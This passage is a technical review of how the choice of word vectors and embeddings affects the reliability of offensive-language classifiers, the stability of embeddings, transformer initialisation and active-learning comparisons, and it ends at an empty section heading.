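Rios and Lwowski asked whether the best word vectors for one dataset or network are also the best for another. They collected 17 public sets of vectors, trained with word2vec, GloVe and fastText on sources that included news, Twitter, web pages and biomedical articles. Their three datasets contained tweets labelled by people for sexism (14,937 tweets), abuse (99,800) or offensive language in general (14,100). The four networks were Kim's convolutional classifier, a model that adds up the word vectors, and two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Rios and Lwowski averaged each score over ten seeds.

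Their two measures both use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Let f(Z, m) be the list of 17 scores that network *m* gets on dataset *Z*, one for each set of vectors. Then

cross-dataset reliability = ρ( f(Z, m), f(Z′, m) ),

cross-model reliability = ρ( f(Z, m), f(Z, m′) ).

If the first measure is high, a developer can choose vectors on one dataset and expect them to be a good choice on another. If the second is high, the developer can expect vectors chosen with one network to be a good choice for another network.

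They repeated everything with three ways of handling the word vectors. The first gave small random vectors to words missing from the file and fine-tuned all vectors. The other two ignored missing words, but one fine-tuned the remaining vectors and the other kept them frozen. The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen offensive tweet above a randomly chosen inoffensive one, so guessing gets 0.5. The table shows averages over the four networks and, for AUC, over the 17 sets.

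| | Random vectors for missing words, fine-tuned | Missing words ignored, fine-tuned | Missing words ignored, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, sexism | .925 | .881 | .840 |
| AUC, abuse | .887 | .886 | .856 |
| AUC, offensive language | .838 | .839 | .804 |
| Reliability, sexism and abuse | .415 | .841 | .878 |
| Reliability, sexism and offensive language | .523 | .766 | .856 |
| Reliability, abuse and offensive language | .695 | .718 | .936 |

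On the sexism data, the treatment of missing words alone made a difference of 4.4 points of AUC, and freezing the word vectors lowered AUC by another 4.1. On the other two datasets, the treatment of missing words made almost no difference. Rios and Lwowski don't explain this. The sexism tweets came from searches for particular words, so some words that are highly informative in this dataset may have been missing from many of the vector files.

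Rios and Lwowski concluded that fine-tuning makes the performance of word vectors erratic across models and datasets, while frozen vectors are reliable. But the models in the middle column also fine-tuned their vectors, and their reliability between sexism and abuse was .841, close to the frozen value. Giving missing words a vector made a larger difference. Coverage may explain this. If a model ignores missing words, files that contain more of the vocabulary of tweets should do better on every dataset, so the rankings will agree. That shared advantage shrinks once missing words have vectors that the model can train.

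The size of the differences between sets also matters, and a rank correlation doesn't measure it. When missing words had vectors and the model fine-tuned everything, the convolutional network's scores on the sexism data ranged only from .910 to .928. Small random differences can reorder sets whose scores are this close. The network's reliability between sexism and abuse was −.085 under this treatment, within the range of about .25 either side of zero that two unrelated rankings of 17 sets would typically give. With frozen vectors it was .938. Fine-tuning therefore made the best set harder to predict but also less important to find.

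Scores varied much more between sets of word vectors when the vectors were frozen. On the general offensive-language data, the convolutional network scored between .666 and .840 with frozen vectors and between .805 and .842 with the fine-tuned treatment that covered missing words. The best frozen set almost matched the best fine-tuned one, so the main risk of freezing was choosing a poor set. For sexism, however, the LSTM's best score was .899 with frozen vectors and .942 with fine-tuning.

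These ranges include sets of word vectors that few people would choose for tweets. Four of the 17 sets came wholly or partly from biomedical text, and one had only 25 numbers per word. The gap between the median set and the best is a fairer guide to how much a reasonable choice matters. For the convolutional network on the offensive-language data, that gap was 3.1 points with frozen vectors and 0.8 points with fine-tuning.

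Rios and Lwowski plotted the cross-model results but did not give the values. When missing words had trainable vectors, some networks' rankings on the sexism data were negatively correlated, including those of the convolutional network and the LSTM. The rankings agreed better with frozen vectors. The LSTM and the GRU, which have similar designs, agreed most consistently.

The choice of word vectors affected the same classifiers far more when the test sentences looked different from the training data. Rios and Lwowski generated 1,424 short sentences by filling templates with words for men and women and with kind or insulting words. With fine-tuning and vectors for missing words, the LSTM trained on abusive tweets scored between .882 and .898 on ordinary test tweets, depending on the word vectors, and between .714 and .892 on the template sentences. The model that adds up word vectors, trained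 on the general offensive-language data, scored between .506 and .798 on the template sentences. Fine-tuning adjusts the vectors of words that occur in the training tweets, so it probably does less for words and combinations that seldom occur there.

They also used the templates to compare error rates on sentences about men and about women. The sets of vectors that gave the smallest difference on one dataset generally did not give the smallest on another. Averaged over the four networks, the correlations between datasets lay between −.32 and .37 under every treatment, including frozen vectors. A set chosen for its accuracy may therefore need a separate check for bias.

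### Training the vectors again

Researchers who train their own word vectors, for instance to include recent text, get slightly different ones each time, whereas a downloaded file gives everyone the same vectors. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured this difference by counting how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two sets of vectors share. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random initialisation. On average, two runs shared four of the ten neighbours of *international*. *Metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three lists, while *egyptian*, *jazz* and *philadelphia* appeared in some lists but not others.

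Zhou, Zheng and Huang (2020), in *RPD*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that different random starts "produce essentially the same embeddings". Their measure compares two whole tables of vectors, E₁ and E₂, after scaling both to the same standard deviation:

RPD = ½ · ‖E₁E₁ᵀ − E₂E₂ᵀ‖² / (‖E₁E₁ᵀ‖ · ‖E₂E₂ᵀ‖).

The matrix E₁E₁ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of word vectors in the first table, and the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. RPD is 0 if all the dot products agree between the two tables, and its maximum is about 1. Changing the random start gave an average RPD of 0.027 for skip-gram and 0.059 for GloVe. Changing the training text gave 0.12 to 0.18 for skip-gram and 0.69 to 0.76 for GloVe.

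Both findings can be true because the two measures capture different things. RPD averages over all pairs of words, most of which have little to do with each other. A list of nearest neighbours depends on the order of a few very similar words, which a tiny shift can change. Suppose the similarity to *international* is 0.60 for *ballet* and 0.59 for *jazz*. A change of 0.02 in either can swap them, and can push one off the list, while hardly affecting the average over all pairs. The training texts also differed, and Wendlandt and colleagues' arts articles came to only 28,161 sentences. The two studies also differ on which method is steadier, since GloVe did better in nearest neighbours and skip-gram did better in RPD.

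These shifts matter for reported gains if they change a model's answers. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of models that differed in their word vectors and counted the test examples on which their predictions disagreed. Adding 1% more text to the data used for the vectors could change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task. The vectors had a lot of influence in this setting because the researchers kept them frozen and used a simple linear model for sentiment.

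Two models can disagree on 15% of examples and still have the same accuracy if each is right in half of the disagreements, but such an even split is rare. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, the difference in accuracy on 2,000 test sentences would have a standard deviation of √(0.15 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. Retraining the vectors alone would then produce differences close to the size of many published gains.

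Larger vectors were steadier. Leszczynski and colleagues trained vectors on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, with between 25 and 800 numbers per word, and stored each number with between 1 and 32 bits. If *M* is the number of bits per word, the percentage of changed predictions roughly followed

C − 1.3 · log₂ M,

where *C* depends on the task. Each doubling of memory therefore cut disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points, until the benefit levelled off at around 1,000 bits per word. For vectors of 100 numbers, going from 1 bit to 4 bits per number would save about 2.6 points.

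They also found that the overlap in nearest neighbours between two sets of vectors predicted disagreement between the models built on them well, with rank correlations of .74 to .92 across tasks and methods. A measure built from the same difference of dot products as RPD, but without its normalisation, did worse, with correlations from −.40 to .56. The missing normalisation may explain part of that failure, since the test compared vectors of different lengths. Even so, a small overall distance between two sets of vectors is weak evidence that models built on them will give the same answers.

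Fine-tuning helps here as well. Wendlandt and colleagues trained nine sets of word2vec vectors with different seeds and used them in a part-of-speech tagger. Accuracy was 95.5% with fine-tuning and 85.0% with frozen vectors, and fine-tuning generally moved the vectors of less stable words further from their starting values. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained more than 10,000 models on Wikipedia text in seven languages and proposed another remedy, which is to align the vectors from several runs by rotation and then average them.

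### Transformers and new tokens

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that developers usually train from random starting values. Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang (2024), in *On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings*, tested whether pretrained vectors would help. They trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, using either GloVe vectors or a common random scheme that keeps all values close to zero. GloVe did worse on all four. They then shrank the GloVe values to match the random ones,

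x* = (x − mean of GloVe values) · σ(random) / σ(GloVe),

where σ is the standard deviation. This keeps the pattern of differences between words and changes only the scale.

| Task | Random | GloVe | Rescaled GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 82.7 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| Inference between sentences (accuracy) | 60.4 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Translation, image captions (BLEU) | 37.3 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
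| Translation, IWSLT 2017 data (BLEU) | 31.8 | 28.7 | 31.9 |

The original GloVe values had a standard deviation of about 0.37, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the random values. Large values can slow training. In translation, the GloVe models performed best only at epoch 20, which appears to have been the last, so longer training might have removed some of their deficit.

Scale also matters because a standard transformer keeps track of word order by adding a vector for each position in the sentence to the vector of the word there. If the word vectors are much larger than the position vectors, the sum contains little information about position. Kim and colleagues tested this on the image captions by switching the position vectors on and off. Switching them on added 7.7 BLEU with random word vectors and 7.5 with rescaled GloVe, but only 2.2 with the original GloVe. Without position vectors,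 GloVe scored higher than random vectors, 31.9 to 29.6.

Smaller values can also lower the score. Kim and colleagues tested token vectors from BERT, a pretrained transformer whose values have a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. On inference between sentences, these gave 66.3%, compared with 60.9% for random vectors. Shuffling the table, which keeps the values but destroys their meaning, reduced the score to 61.0%. Shrinking the values to the random scale, which keeps the meaning, reduced it to 60.3%. The benefit therefore depended on both the meaning and the scale, and the rescaling that had helped GloVe removed it. Vectors from T5, another pretrained transformer, had standard deviations of 11 to 23. T5 handles position in a different part of the network, so its token vectors did not have to stay small. On the IWSLT data, vectors from its multilingual version cut the score from 32.4 to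 15.7, and rescaling raised it to 32.9.

Developers face a related choice when they adapt a pretrained language model to another language with a new vocabulary, because the new tokens have no vectors yet. Kim and colleagues describe two methods that build these vectors from existing ones. In 2022, Benjamin Minixhofer and colleagues started each new token from a combination of its nearest neighbours' vectors in a pretrained model. In 2023, Konstantin Dobler and Gerard de Melo copied the vectors of tokens that the old and new vocabularies share, and started each remaining token from a weighted average of the most similar shared ones. Such methods may use separately trained word vectors to judge which tokens are similar, but they don't put those vectors into the model, which avoids the mismatch in scale that hurt results with GloVe. Part of any gain over random starting vectors may therefore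 come from a better scale rather than from the use of similar tokens. Drawing the random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the model's existing vectors would help to separate the two effects.

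## Active learning: a replication that turned on the word vectors

In the experiments so far, researchers could change a model's starting vectors without changing its training examples. In active learning, the model picks which unlabelled examples people should label next, so its word vectors can also affect which data it learns from. Lowell and colleagues' active learning results changed depending on whether they used word2vec or GloVe.

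### The active-learning loop

The usual form, pool-based active learning, starts from a large pool of unlabelled examples and a fixed budget for labelling:

1. Draw a small set of examples from the pool at random and have people label them.
2. Train a model on all the examples labelled so far.
3. Use the model to score every example still in the pool.
4. Have people label the examples with the highest scores, and add them to the training data.
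5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out.

The scoring rule in step 3 is called the acquisition function. The baseline is i.i.d. sampling, which draws each new batch uniformly at random. The gain from an acquisition function is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples it selects minus the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on an equal number of random examples.

Active learning can save a lot of labelling. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. To reach a 5% error rate, they needed 835 labelled images with random sampling and 295 with their best acquisition function.

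Researchers usually measure such savings by simulation. They hide the labels in an already labelled dataset and reveal each one when the model selects that example, so they can try many acquisition functions on the same data. A team with a real labelling budget can't do this, because finding out whether another acquisition function would have done better means paying for more labels. It has to rely on published comparisons, so it matters whether those comparisons still hold with different word vectors.

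### How a model scores an example

Most acquisition functions favour examples that the model is unsure about. Entropy sampling picks the examples *x* with the highest value of

H(x) = −Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x) log P(yⱼ | x),

where P(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the model gives to label *j*. With two labels, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95–5 prediction has an entropy of 0.20. A close relative called least confidence picks the examples whose most probable label has the lowest probability. The two rules always agree on the order when there are two labels, but can disagree when there are more.

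Query by committee trains several models and picks the examples on which they disagree most. Lowell and colleagues used committees of ten, and trained each member on a different random resample of the labelled data. For text classification they measured disagreement by

(1/C) Σ_c Σⱼ P_c(yⱼ | x) log [ P_c(yⱼ | x) / P̄(yⱼ | x) ],

where *C* is the number of models, P_c is the prediction of model *c*, and P̄ is the average prediction of the committee. The value is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

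Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, gets its disagreement from a single network. Dropout normally switches off random parts of a network only during training. If it stays on afterwards, the network can give a different prediction each time it processes the same sentence. In its original form, BALD picks the examples whose labels should reveal most about the network's weights. Gal and colleagues estimated this from *T* passes through the network as

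H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that all the passes share and leaves only their disagreement. The result can be rearranged into the committee formula above, with dropout passes in place of separately trained models.

The two text studies discussed below used a simpler rule under the same name. It treats each pass as a vote for one label and scores an example by

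1 − (votes for the most popular label) / T.

Three invented sentences, each with ten passes and two possible labels, show how the rules differ.

| Probability of "positive" over ten passes | Entropy of the average | Original BALD | Vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 every time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 five times, 0.05 five times | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 five times, 0.49 five times | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

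Entropy sampling can't separate the three sentences. Original BALD scores the sentence in the middle row much higher than the other two, while the vote rule scores it the same as the one in the bottom row, where the passes hardly differ. The vote rule is closer to what Gal and colleagues call variation ratios. In their digit experiment, variation ratios needed 295 labels and original BALD needed 335. The exact form of an acquisition function is therefore also a design choice, and it may not be clear from the function's name.

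### The 2018 study

Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, asked whether any acquisition function could be relied on to work the first time, on a new problem. Earlier papers had typically tested one task and one model, on one or two datasets. Siddhant and Lipton covered three tasks, with two datasets each:

- sentence classification, on film reviews and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by what they ask about;
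- named-entity recognition, which means finding and classifying names in text, on the CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes 5.0 datasets;
- semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom, on CoNLL 2005 and CoNLL 2012.

For sentence classification, Siddhant and Lipton used Kim's convolutional network and a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Both started from GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 6 billion tokens. Each experiment began with a random 2% of the data, added another 2% per round, and stopped at 50%. They trained a new network from scratch in every round and averaged the results over three runs with different random starts. In all, they trained networks about 3,000 times.

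Siddhant and Lipton also tried to avoid two ways in which a simulation can make active learning look better than it is. Many researchers had chosen their network's settings using the full labelled dataset and only then hidden the labels, which a team with a real labelling budget couldn't do. They chose theirs using only the initial 2%. If a dataset came with a separate validation set, they used it to decide when to stop training, but only the same percentage of it as they had labelled of the training data.

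They compared i.i.d. sampling with a classic uncertainty rule (least confidence, for sentence classification) and with two versions of BALD. One version used dropout, and the other used a network that stores a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new values on every pass. Active learning beat i.i.d. sampling in every case, and the two versions of BALD did best overall. On entity recognition, active learning reached 98–99% of the full-dataset score with 20% of the labels, while i.i.d. sampling needed 50%.

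Siddhant and Lipton also reported that active learning did much better with neural networks than with simpler models. Lu, Henchion and Mac Namee (2019) pointed out in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Representations Based on Word-Embeddings in Active Learning* that, for sentence classification, the simpler classifier used word counts while the networks used GloVe vectors. Part of the networks' advantage may therefore have come from the vectors.

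### The mismatch

In a paper finalised in November 2019, Lowell and colleagues asked how reliably active learning beats i.i.d. sampling and whether the examples one model picks are useful for training a different model. Their text-classification set-up was close to the one from 2018.

| | Siddhant and Lipton | Lowell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Film reviews, TREC | Film reviews, TREC, subjectivity, customer reviews |
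| Neural classifiers | Convolutional, recurrent | Convolutional, recurrent |
| Simpler classifier | Support vector machine | Support vector machine |
| Random start | 2% | 2.5% |
| Acquisition functions | Least confidence, two versions of BALD | Entropy, query by committee, BALD with dropout |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Starting vectors | GloVe | word2vec at first, then GloVe |

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Its version of entropy sampling picks the examples closest to that boundary.

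Despite these similarities, Lowell and colleagues' results at first differed greatly from the earlier ones. They found that "much of the difference was due to our use of word2vec" instead of GloVe to initialise the word vectors. They called it disconcerting that factors "that one may think are minor design decisions" could make a pronounced difference to the performance of active-learning strategies.

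The passage is only a few sentences long and doesn't identify the datasets or networks involved. The final paper contains no word2vec results, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. The support vector machine can't have been affected when it picked its own examples, because it represents a text by weighted word counts, not word vectors.

It is also unclear whether the discrepancy was in the scores or in the gains from active learning. If scores had dropped equally under active learning and i.i.d. sampling, the conclusion about active learning would have been the same. The remark about active-learning strategies suggests that the vectors changed how active learning compared with i.i.d. sampling, but confirming that would require comparing the word2vec runs with matching i.i.d. runs.

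### How word vectors could change the gain

Lowell and colleagues did not test why the vectors mattered, but the reason may be that active learning starts with very little labelled data. On TREC, the starting 2.5% of the pool is about 119 questions, spread over six categories. The smallest category makes up 1.6% of the dataset, so a random start would contain about two examples of it. A network can learn little about individual words from so few questions, and its predictions probably depend heavily on its pretrained vectors.

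Suppose that after the first round, a network with GloVe vectors gives a film-review sentence a 55% chance of being positive, while the same network with word2vec vectors gives it 90%. The entropies of these predictions are 0.69 and 0.33, so active learning is likely to select the sentence for labelling with GloVe and a different one with word2vec. The two networks then train on different examples in the next round, which can make their predictions uncertain for different sentences again. These differences in the training data can build up over many rounds.

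Under i.i.d. sampling, the choice of training examples doesn't depend on the word vectors, so changing the vectors affects the score only through the network. In active learning, the vectors also affect which examples are selected for training. Active learning's gain over i.i.d. sampling could therefore change even if the two sets of vectors were equally good on any fixed set of examples.

Part of this explanation has some support. In one experiment, Lowell and colleagues trained the convolutional network to classify customer reviews, using examples that different models had picked by query by committee. With 20% of the pool labelled, the network scored 74.9% when trained on examples picked by either itself or the support vector machine, and 65.2% when trained on those picked by the recurrent network. The choice of examples can evidently matter a great deal, but no one has tested whether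 networks that start from word2vec and GloVe really choose different ones.

Zhang and Wallace's comparison, which used all the training data and no active learning, is the closest guide to the size of the effect. On these four datasets, word2vec and GloVe differed by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and each was ahead on two. The differences may well be larger when a network has only a few hundred labelled examples. Because word2vec was not consistently worse, weaker vectors are unlikely to explain the whole mismatch.

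### What remained after the switch to GloVe

The published results all use GloVe for the neural classifiers. Lowell and colleagues reported accuracy with 10% and 20% of the pool labelled. Three classifiers, four datasets and these two budgets give 24 combinations. When the same model picked the examples and learned from them, at least one acquisition function beat i.i.d. sampling in 18 of the 24 (75%).

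Lowell and colleagues found that at least one acquisition function beat i.i.d. sampling in 75% of combinations, but this would happen in about 72% of them by chance if all strategies were equally good. The neural networks had three acquisition functions each and the support vector machine had two, so i.i.d. sampling would come first by chance in a quarter of the neural combinations and a third of the others. A team with a real budget also has to choose one acquisition function in advance. Individually, the functions beat i.i.d. sampling in 39 of 64 comparisons, or 60.9%.

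| Dataset | A model's own choices beat i.i.d. sampling | Another model's choices beat i.i.d. sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6 of 16 | 11 of 32 |
| Subjectivity | 16 of 16 | 19 of 32 |
| TREC | 7 of 16 | 8 of 32 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | 10 of 32 |
| All four | 39 of 64 | 48 of 128 |

The subjectivity dataset accounts for the whole advantage in the middle column. On the other three datasets, active learning won 23 of 48 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, later found a similar result with newer text representations: active learning did worse than random sampling in 51.82% of comparisons.

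Most of the gains were also small. Over the 64 comparisons, the median gain was 0.2 points and the average was below 0.1, and 27 of the differences were half a point or less in either direction. The tables give averages over ten runs without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. The median gain is no larger than the smallest difference that Zhang and Wallace found between word2vec and GloVe on these datasets. If switching vectors shifted an active-learning score and its i.i.d. baseline by even slightly different amounts, many of these comparisons could reverse.

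The choice of network mattered too. Active learning beat i.i.d. sampling in 19 of 24 comparisons with the convolutional network but in only 10 of 24 with the recurrent network, although both networks started from GloVe vectors. With the convolutional network, entropy sampling and BALD each beat i.i.d. sampling in seven of eight comparisons.

On TREC, whether active learning appears to help the convolutional network can depend on when labelling stops. The figures in brackets are gains over i.i.d. sampling.

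| Strategy | 10% of the pool (about 476 questions) | 20% of the pool (about 952 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. sampling | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Entropy | 69.0% (−1.9) | 77.3% (+1.2) |
| Query by committee | 62.8% (−8.1) | 73.7% (−2.4) |
| BALD | 71.0% (+0.1) | 79.8% (+3.7) |

A team that labelled 476 questions would have concluded that entropy sampling does harm, and could not have known that the result would reverse by 952 questions. Comparing the two strategies before spending the rest of the budget would not have been a reliable test, and would have required a random sample to compare against.

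Even with GloVe, the two studies did not fully agree. Both tested the two neural classifiers on film reviews and TREC with an uncertainty rule and with BALD. In those settings, Lowell and colleagues found that active learning beat i.i.d. sampling in 9 of 16 comparisons, whereas Siddhant and Lipton had found an advantage in every case. Other differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. Lowell and colleagues made their own split of TREC into training and test questions. They also measured uncertainty with entropy instead of least confidence, and the two measures can rank questions differently when there are six categories. Siddhant and Lipton judged whole learning curves, up to 50% of the data, so a strategy that fell behind at 10% could still have looked better overall.

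### Passing the data to another model

Labelled datasets often remain in use after the models that helped choose their examples have been replaced. A company might collect training data with a support vector machine and later switch to a neural network. To test whether the data would still be useful, Lowell and colleagues used one model to pick the examples and trained a different one on them. The second model outperformed the same model trained on a random sample in only 37.5% of comparisons.

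When the convolutional network trained on customer reviews that the recurrent network had picked, it scored 65.2%, which was 8.9 points below its score on a random sample of the same size. No combination of the two models and an acquisition function consistently beat random sampling. Transfer worked better with pretrained transformers. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) found that 40 of 72 transfers did significantly better than random sampling and 17 did significantly worse.

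Lowell and colleagues compared networks trained on examples they had chosen themselves with networks of the same kind trained on examples chosen by another model. The two had nearly the same internal representations, even where their accuracy differed. To measure this, the researchers took each test sentence, ranked all the others by how similar they were to it inside each network, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlations were between 0.956 and 0.997. One possible reason is that all these networks started from the same GloVe vectors, which would have given them similar representations before they saw any labels.

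### More consistent gains in entity recognition

Active learning did better at finding names in text. For this task, both studies adapted the uncertainty rule to whole sentences, because the model has to label every word. The rule picks the sentences with the lowest value of

(1/n) log P(most likely labels | x),

where *n* is the number of words. Without the division by *n*, the rule would favour long sentences, since the probability of getting every label right shrinks with each extra word.

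Lowell and colleagues tested two models on CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes 5.0. One was a conditional random field, an older method that labels all the words in a sentence jointly. The other was a neural network that started from GloVe word vectors and was based on Siddhant and Lipton's published code. Active learning beat random (i.i.d.) sampling in 13 of 16 comparisons (81.3%) when a model was trained on examples it had selected itself, and in 14 of 16 (87.5%) when it was trained on the other model's selections. The three exceptions with self-selected examples, including one tie, all came from the neural network on OntoNotes. With 20% of the pool labelled, for example, its F1 score was 84.8 with uncertainty-based selection and 85.2 with random sampling.

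On CoNLL 2003, letting a model choose which examples to label improved F1 by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Such a small gain in score can correspond to a large saving in labels, so this result is compatible with Siddhant and Lipton's finding that active learning needed 20% of the labels where i.i.d. sampling needed 50%. In the experiments by Lowell and colleagues, doubling the randomly chosen examples from 10% to 20% of the pool raised the neural network's score by only 1.7 points, from 87.4 to 89.1. The uncertainty rule reached 89.6 with 20%. As the learning curve flattens, random sampling needs more and more labels to gain another half point.

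## Active-learning comparisons on newer text representations

The neural networks in Lowell and colleagues' study started from word vectors, but most text classifiers now start from a pretrained transformer. Some teams fine-tune the transformer on their labelled examples. Others leave it frozen, use it to turn each text into a single list of numbers called an embedding, and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* that the best acquisition function still depended on the embedding model and the task, even though large pretrained models already separate many kinds of text well.

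Lu and colleagues compared text representations for active learning in 2019, and in 2022 Christopher Schröder, Andreas Niekler and Martin Potthast compared uncertainty rules on fine-tuned transformers. Silcock and Löwe noted in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) that comparisons on fine-tuned transformers have found no consistently best strategy. Fine-tuning changes the representation in every round, which makes it hard to tell how much the original representation contributed. Rauch and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the embeddings.

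### Seven embedding models and ten tasks

Rauch and colleagues used five models from near the top of MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models, and two smaller transformers, BERT and ModernBERT. They computed each text's embedding once and trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings. For each label, this classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, then converts the sums into probabilities.

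The ten datasets had between two and 77 labels. After an initial batch, active learning ran for 20 rounds, up to a total of 500 to 5,000 labelled texts depending on the dataset. Rauch and colleagues ran everything with five seeds, and compared random sampling with seven acquisition functions. Besides entropy sampling, these included:

- margin sampling, which picks the texts with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels;
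- CoreSet, which picks texts whose embeddings are far from those of all the texts chosen so far;
- TypiClust, which groups the embeddings into clusters and picks typical texts from them;
- BADGE, which looks for texts that are both uncertain and different from one another.

Margin sampling, like least confidence, can rank texts differently from entropy sampling only when there are more than two labels. Suppose a classifier gives one text probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Margin sampling selects the first text because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller (0.01 against 0.25), while entropy sampling selects the second because its entropy is higher (1.04 against 0.86).

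BADGE computes how strongly each text would change the classifier's weights if its most likely label were correct. For logistic regression, the change for label *j* is proportional to

(P(yⱼ | x) − tⱼ) · h(x),

where h(x) is the embedding and tⱼ is 1 for the most likely label and 0 for the others. Joining these lists for all the labels gives a vector that is long when the classifier is unsure, and BADGE picks a varied batch with a preference for long vectors. Because the embedding is part of the formula, BADGE depends on it more directly than margin sampling does.

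BADGE, entropy and margin sampling did best overall, each winning 62% to 74% of its comparisons on average, while CoreSet won only 15%. Which of the three did best depended on the task. Margin sampling was the best strategy in 76% to 94% of cases on AG News, DBPedia and TREC, but seldom on Banking77 (questions from bank customers), Yelp reviews and MNLI (inference between sentences), where entropy and BADGE did better.

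Margin sampling did well with all seven embedding models, but BADGE came first notably more often with embeddings from the large models, except Stella, than with those from BERT. Testing BADGE only on BERT embeddings could therefore underestimate how well it works with larger models.

These win rates don't measure how much accuracy a poor choice would lose, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 5. Rauch and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves but gave no table of scores by strategy. On the three datasets with only two labels, any difference between margin and entropy must come from details such as how the software breaks ties.

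Performance profiles keep some of the information that win rates lose. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) applies them to active learning for document screening. For each dataset *d*, the method divides the score of strategy *s* by the best strategy's score to get r(s, d). The profile is then

p(s, τ) = share of datasets with r(s, d) ≥ τ.

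If strategies A and B each win on half the datasets, their win rates are equal. But if A trails by 2% where it loses and B trails by 20%, A's profile at τ = 0.98 is 1 and B's is 0.5, which makes A the safer choice.

### The first labelled batch

Most studies choose the first batch at random, because uncertainty rules need a trained model. Rauch and colleagues compared random selection with TypiClust and CoreSet by training the classifier only on first batches of up to 5,000 texts.

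Across the 70 pairings of embedding model and dataset, TypiClust performed best most often for batches of up to about 250 to 300 texts. With larger batches, random selection was competitive. CoreSet did worse than random selection throughout, perhaps because it selects texts that lie far from all the others, and these are often unusual.

The benefit of TypiClust was clearest on Banking77, which has 77 labels. If all the labels were equally common, a random batch of 100 texts would miss about 21 of them. Picking typical texts from different clusters should cover more labels if the embeddings group similar questions together. With NV-Embed-v2, the top model on the leaderboard, the advantage remained even when the first batch had more than 500 texts. On QNLI, which has only two labels, TypiClust and random selection hardly differed, even with 50 texts.

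Rauch and colleagues then continued with active learning from both kinds of first batch. On Banking77 with NV-Embed-v2, they reported an early accuracy difference of more than "0.05-0.10 %". The percent sign is probably a mistake, since they call the gain substantial. Read as fractions, the figures would mean 5 to 10 percentage points. The lead generally faded within five to ten rounds. Five rounds on Banking77 correspond to at least 1,250 labels, so a team with a small labelling budget could finish while the choice of first batch still affected accuracy.

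How the first batch was chosen had little effect on the overall ranking of strategies. Entropy sampling beat TypiClust as an acquisition function in 69% of comparisons after a random start and in 73% after a TypiClust start. Bayer, Lutz and Reuter (2026) reported in *ActiveLLM* that letting a language model choose the examples improved BERT classifiers when very few labels were available.

A biased first batch can do more lasting damage. Silcock and Löwe studied searches for a rare kind of document, where a random batch would contain hardly any examples. Developers often find their first examples with keywords, which favour some parts of the target over others. To imitate this, Silcock and Löwe built a task of finding hate speech against religious groups, in which the initial examples of hate speech were all about Muslims. They also ran the task with initial examples covering all the religious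 groups, and built a second task from AG News.

In both tasks, about 1% of the documents belonged to the target class. Each run started with 100 labelled documents, half of them from the target class, and added 1,000 more over ten rounds. Silcock and Löwe used DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer, as the classifier and fine-tuned it again in every round. They repeated each setting 25 times, with the same starting documents for every strategy.

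One of their strategies, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then picks the documents that look least like those already labelled.

| Strategy | F1, AG News, unbiased start | F1, hate speech, unbiased start | Hate speech against the missing groups found, biased start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.52 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Least confidence | 0.69 | 0.05 | 2% |
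| BADGE | 0.66 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.58 | 0.19 | 55% |

Least confidence beat random sampling by 17 points of F1 on AG News but trailed it by 8 points on hate speech, even with an unbiased start. With the biased start, least confidence found on average about one of the 63 test comments that attacked other religious groups, while discriminative active learning found about 35.

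Silcock and Löwe's explanation is that a classifier trained on comments about Muslims confidently labels attacks on other groups as harmless, so a rule that selects uncertain examples seldom picks them. On AG News, by contrast, every strategy except random sampling recovered at least 86% of the topic missing from the biased starting data. Two datasets are too few to show which tasks are at risk. None of the hate-speech classifiers was accurate enough to rely on, since fewer than a fifth of the comments they flagged belonged to the target class.

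### Classifier and representation against acquisition function

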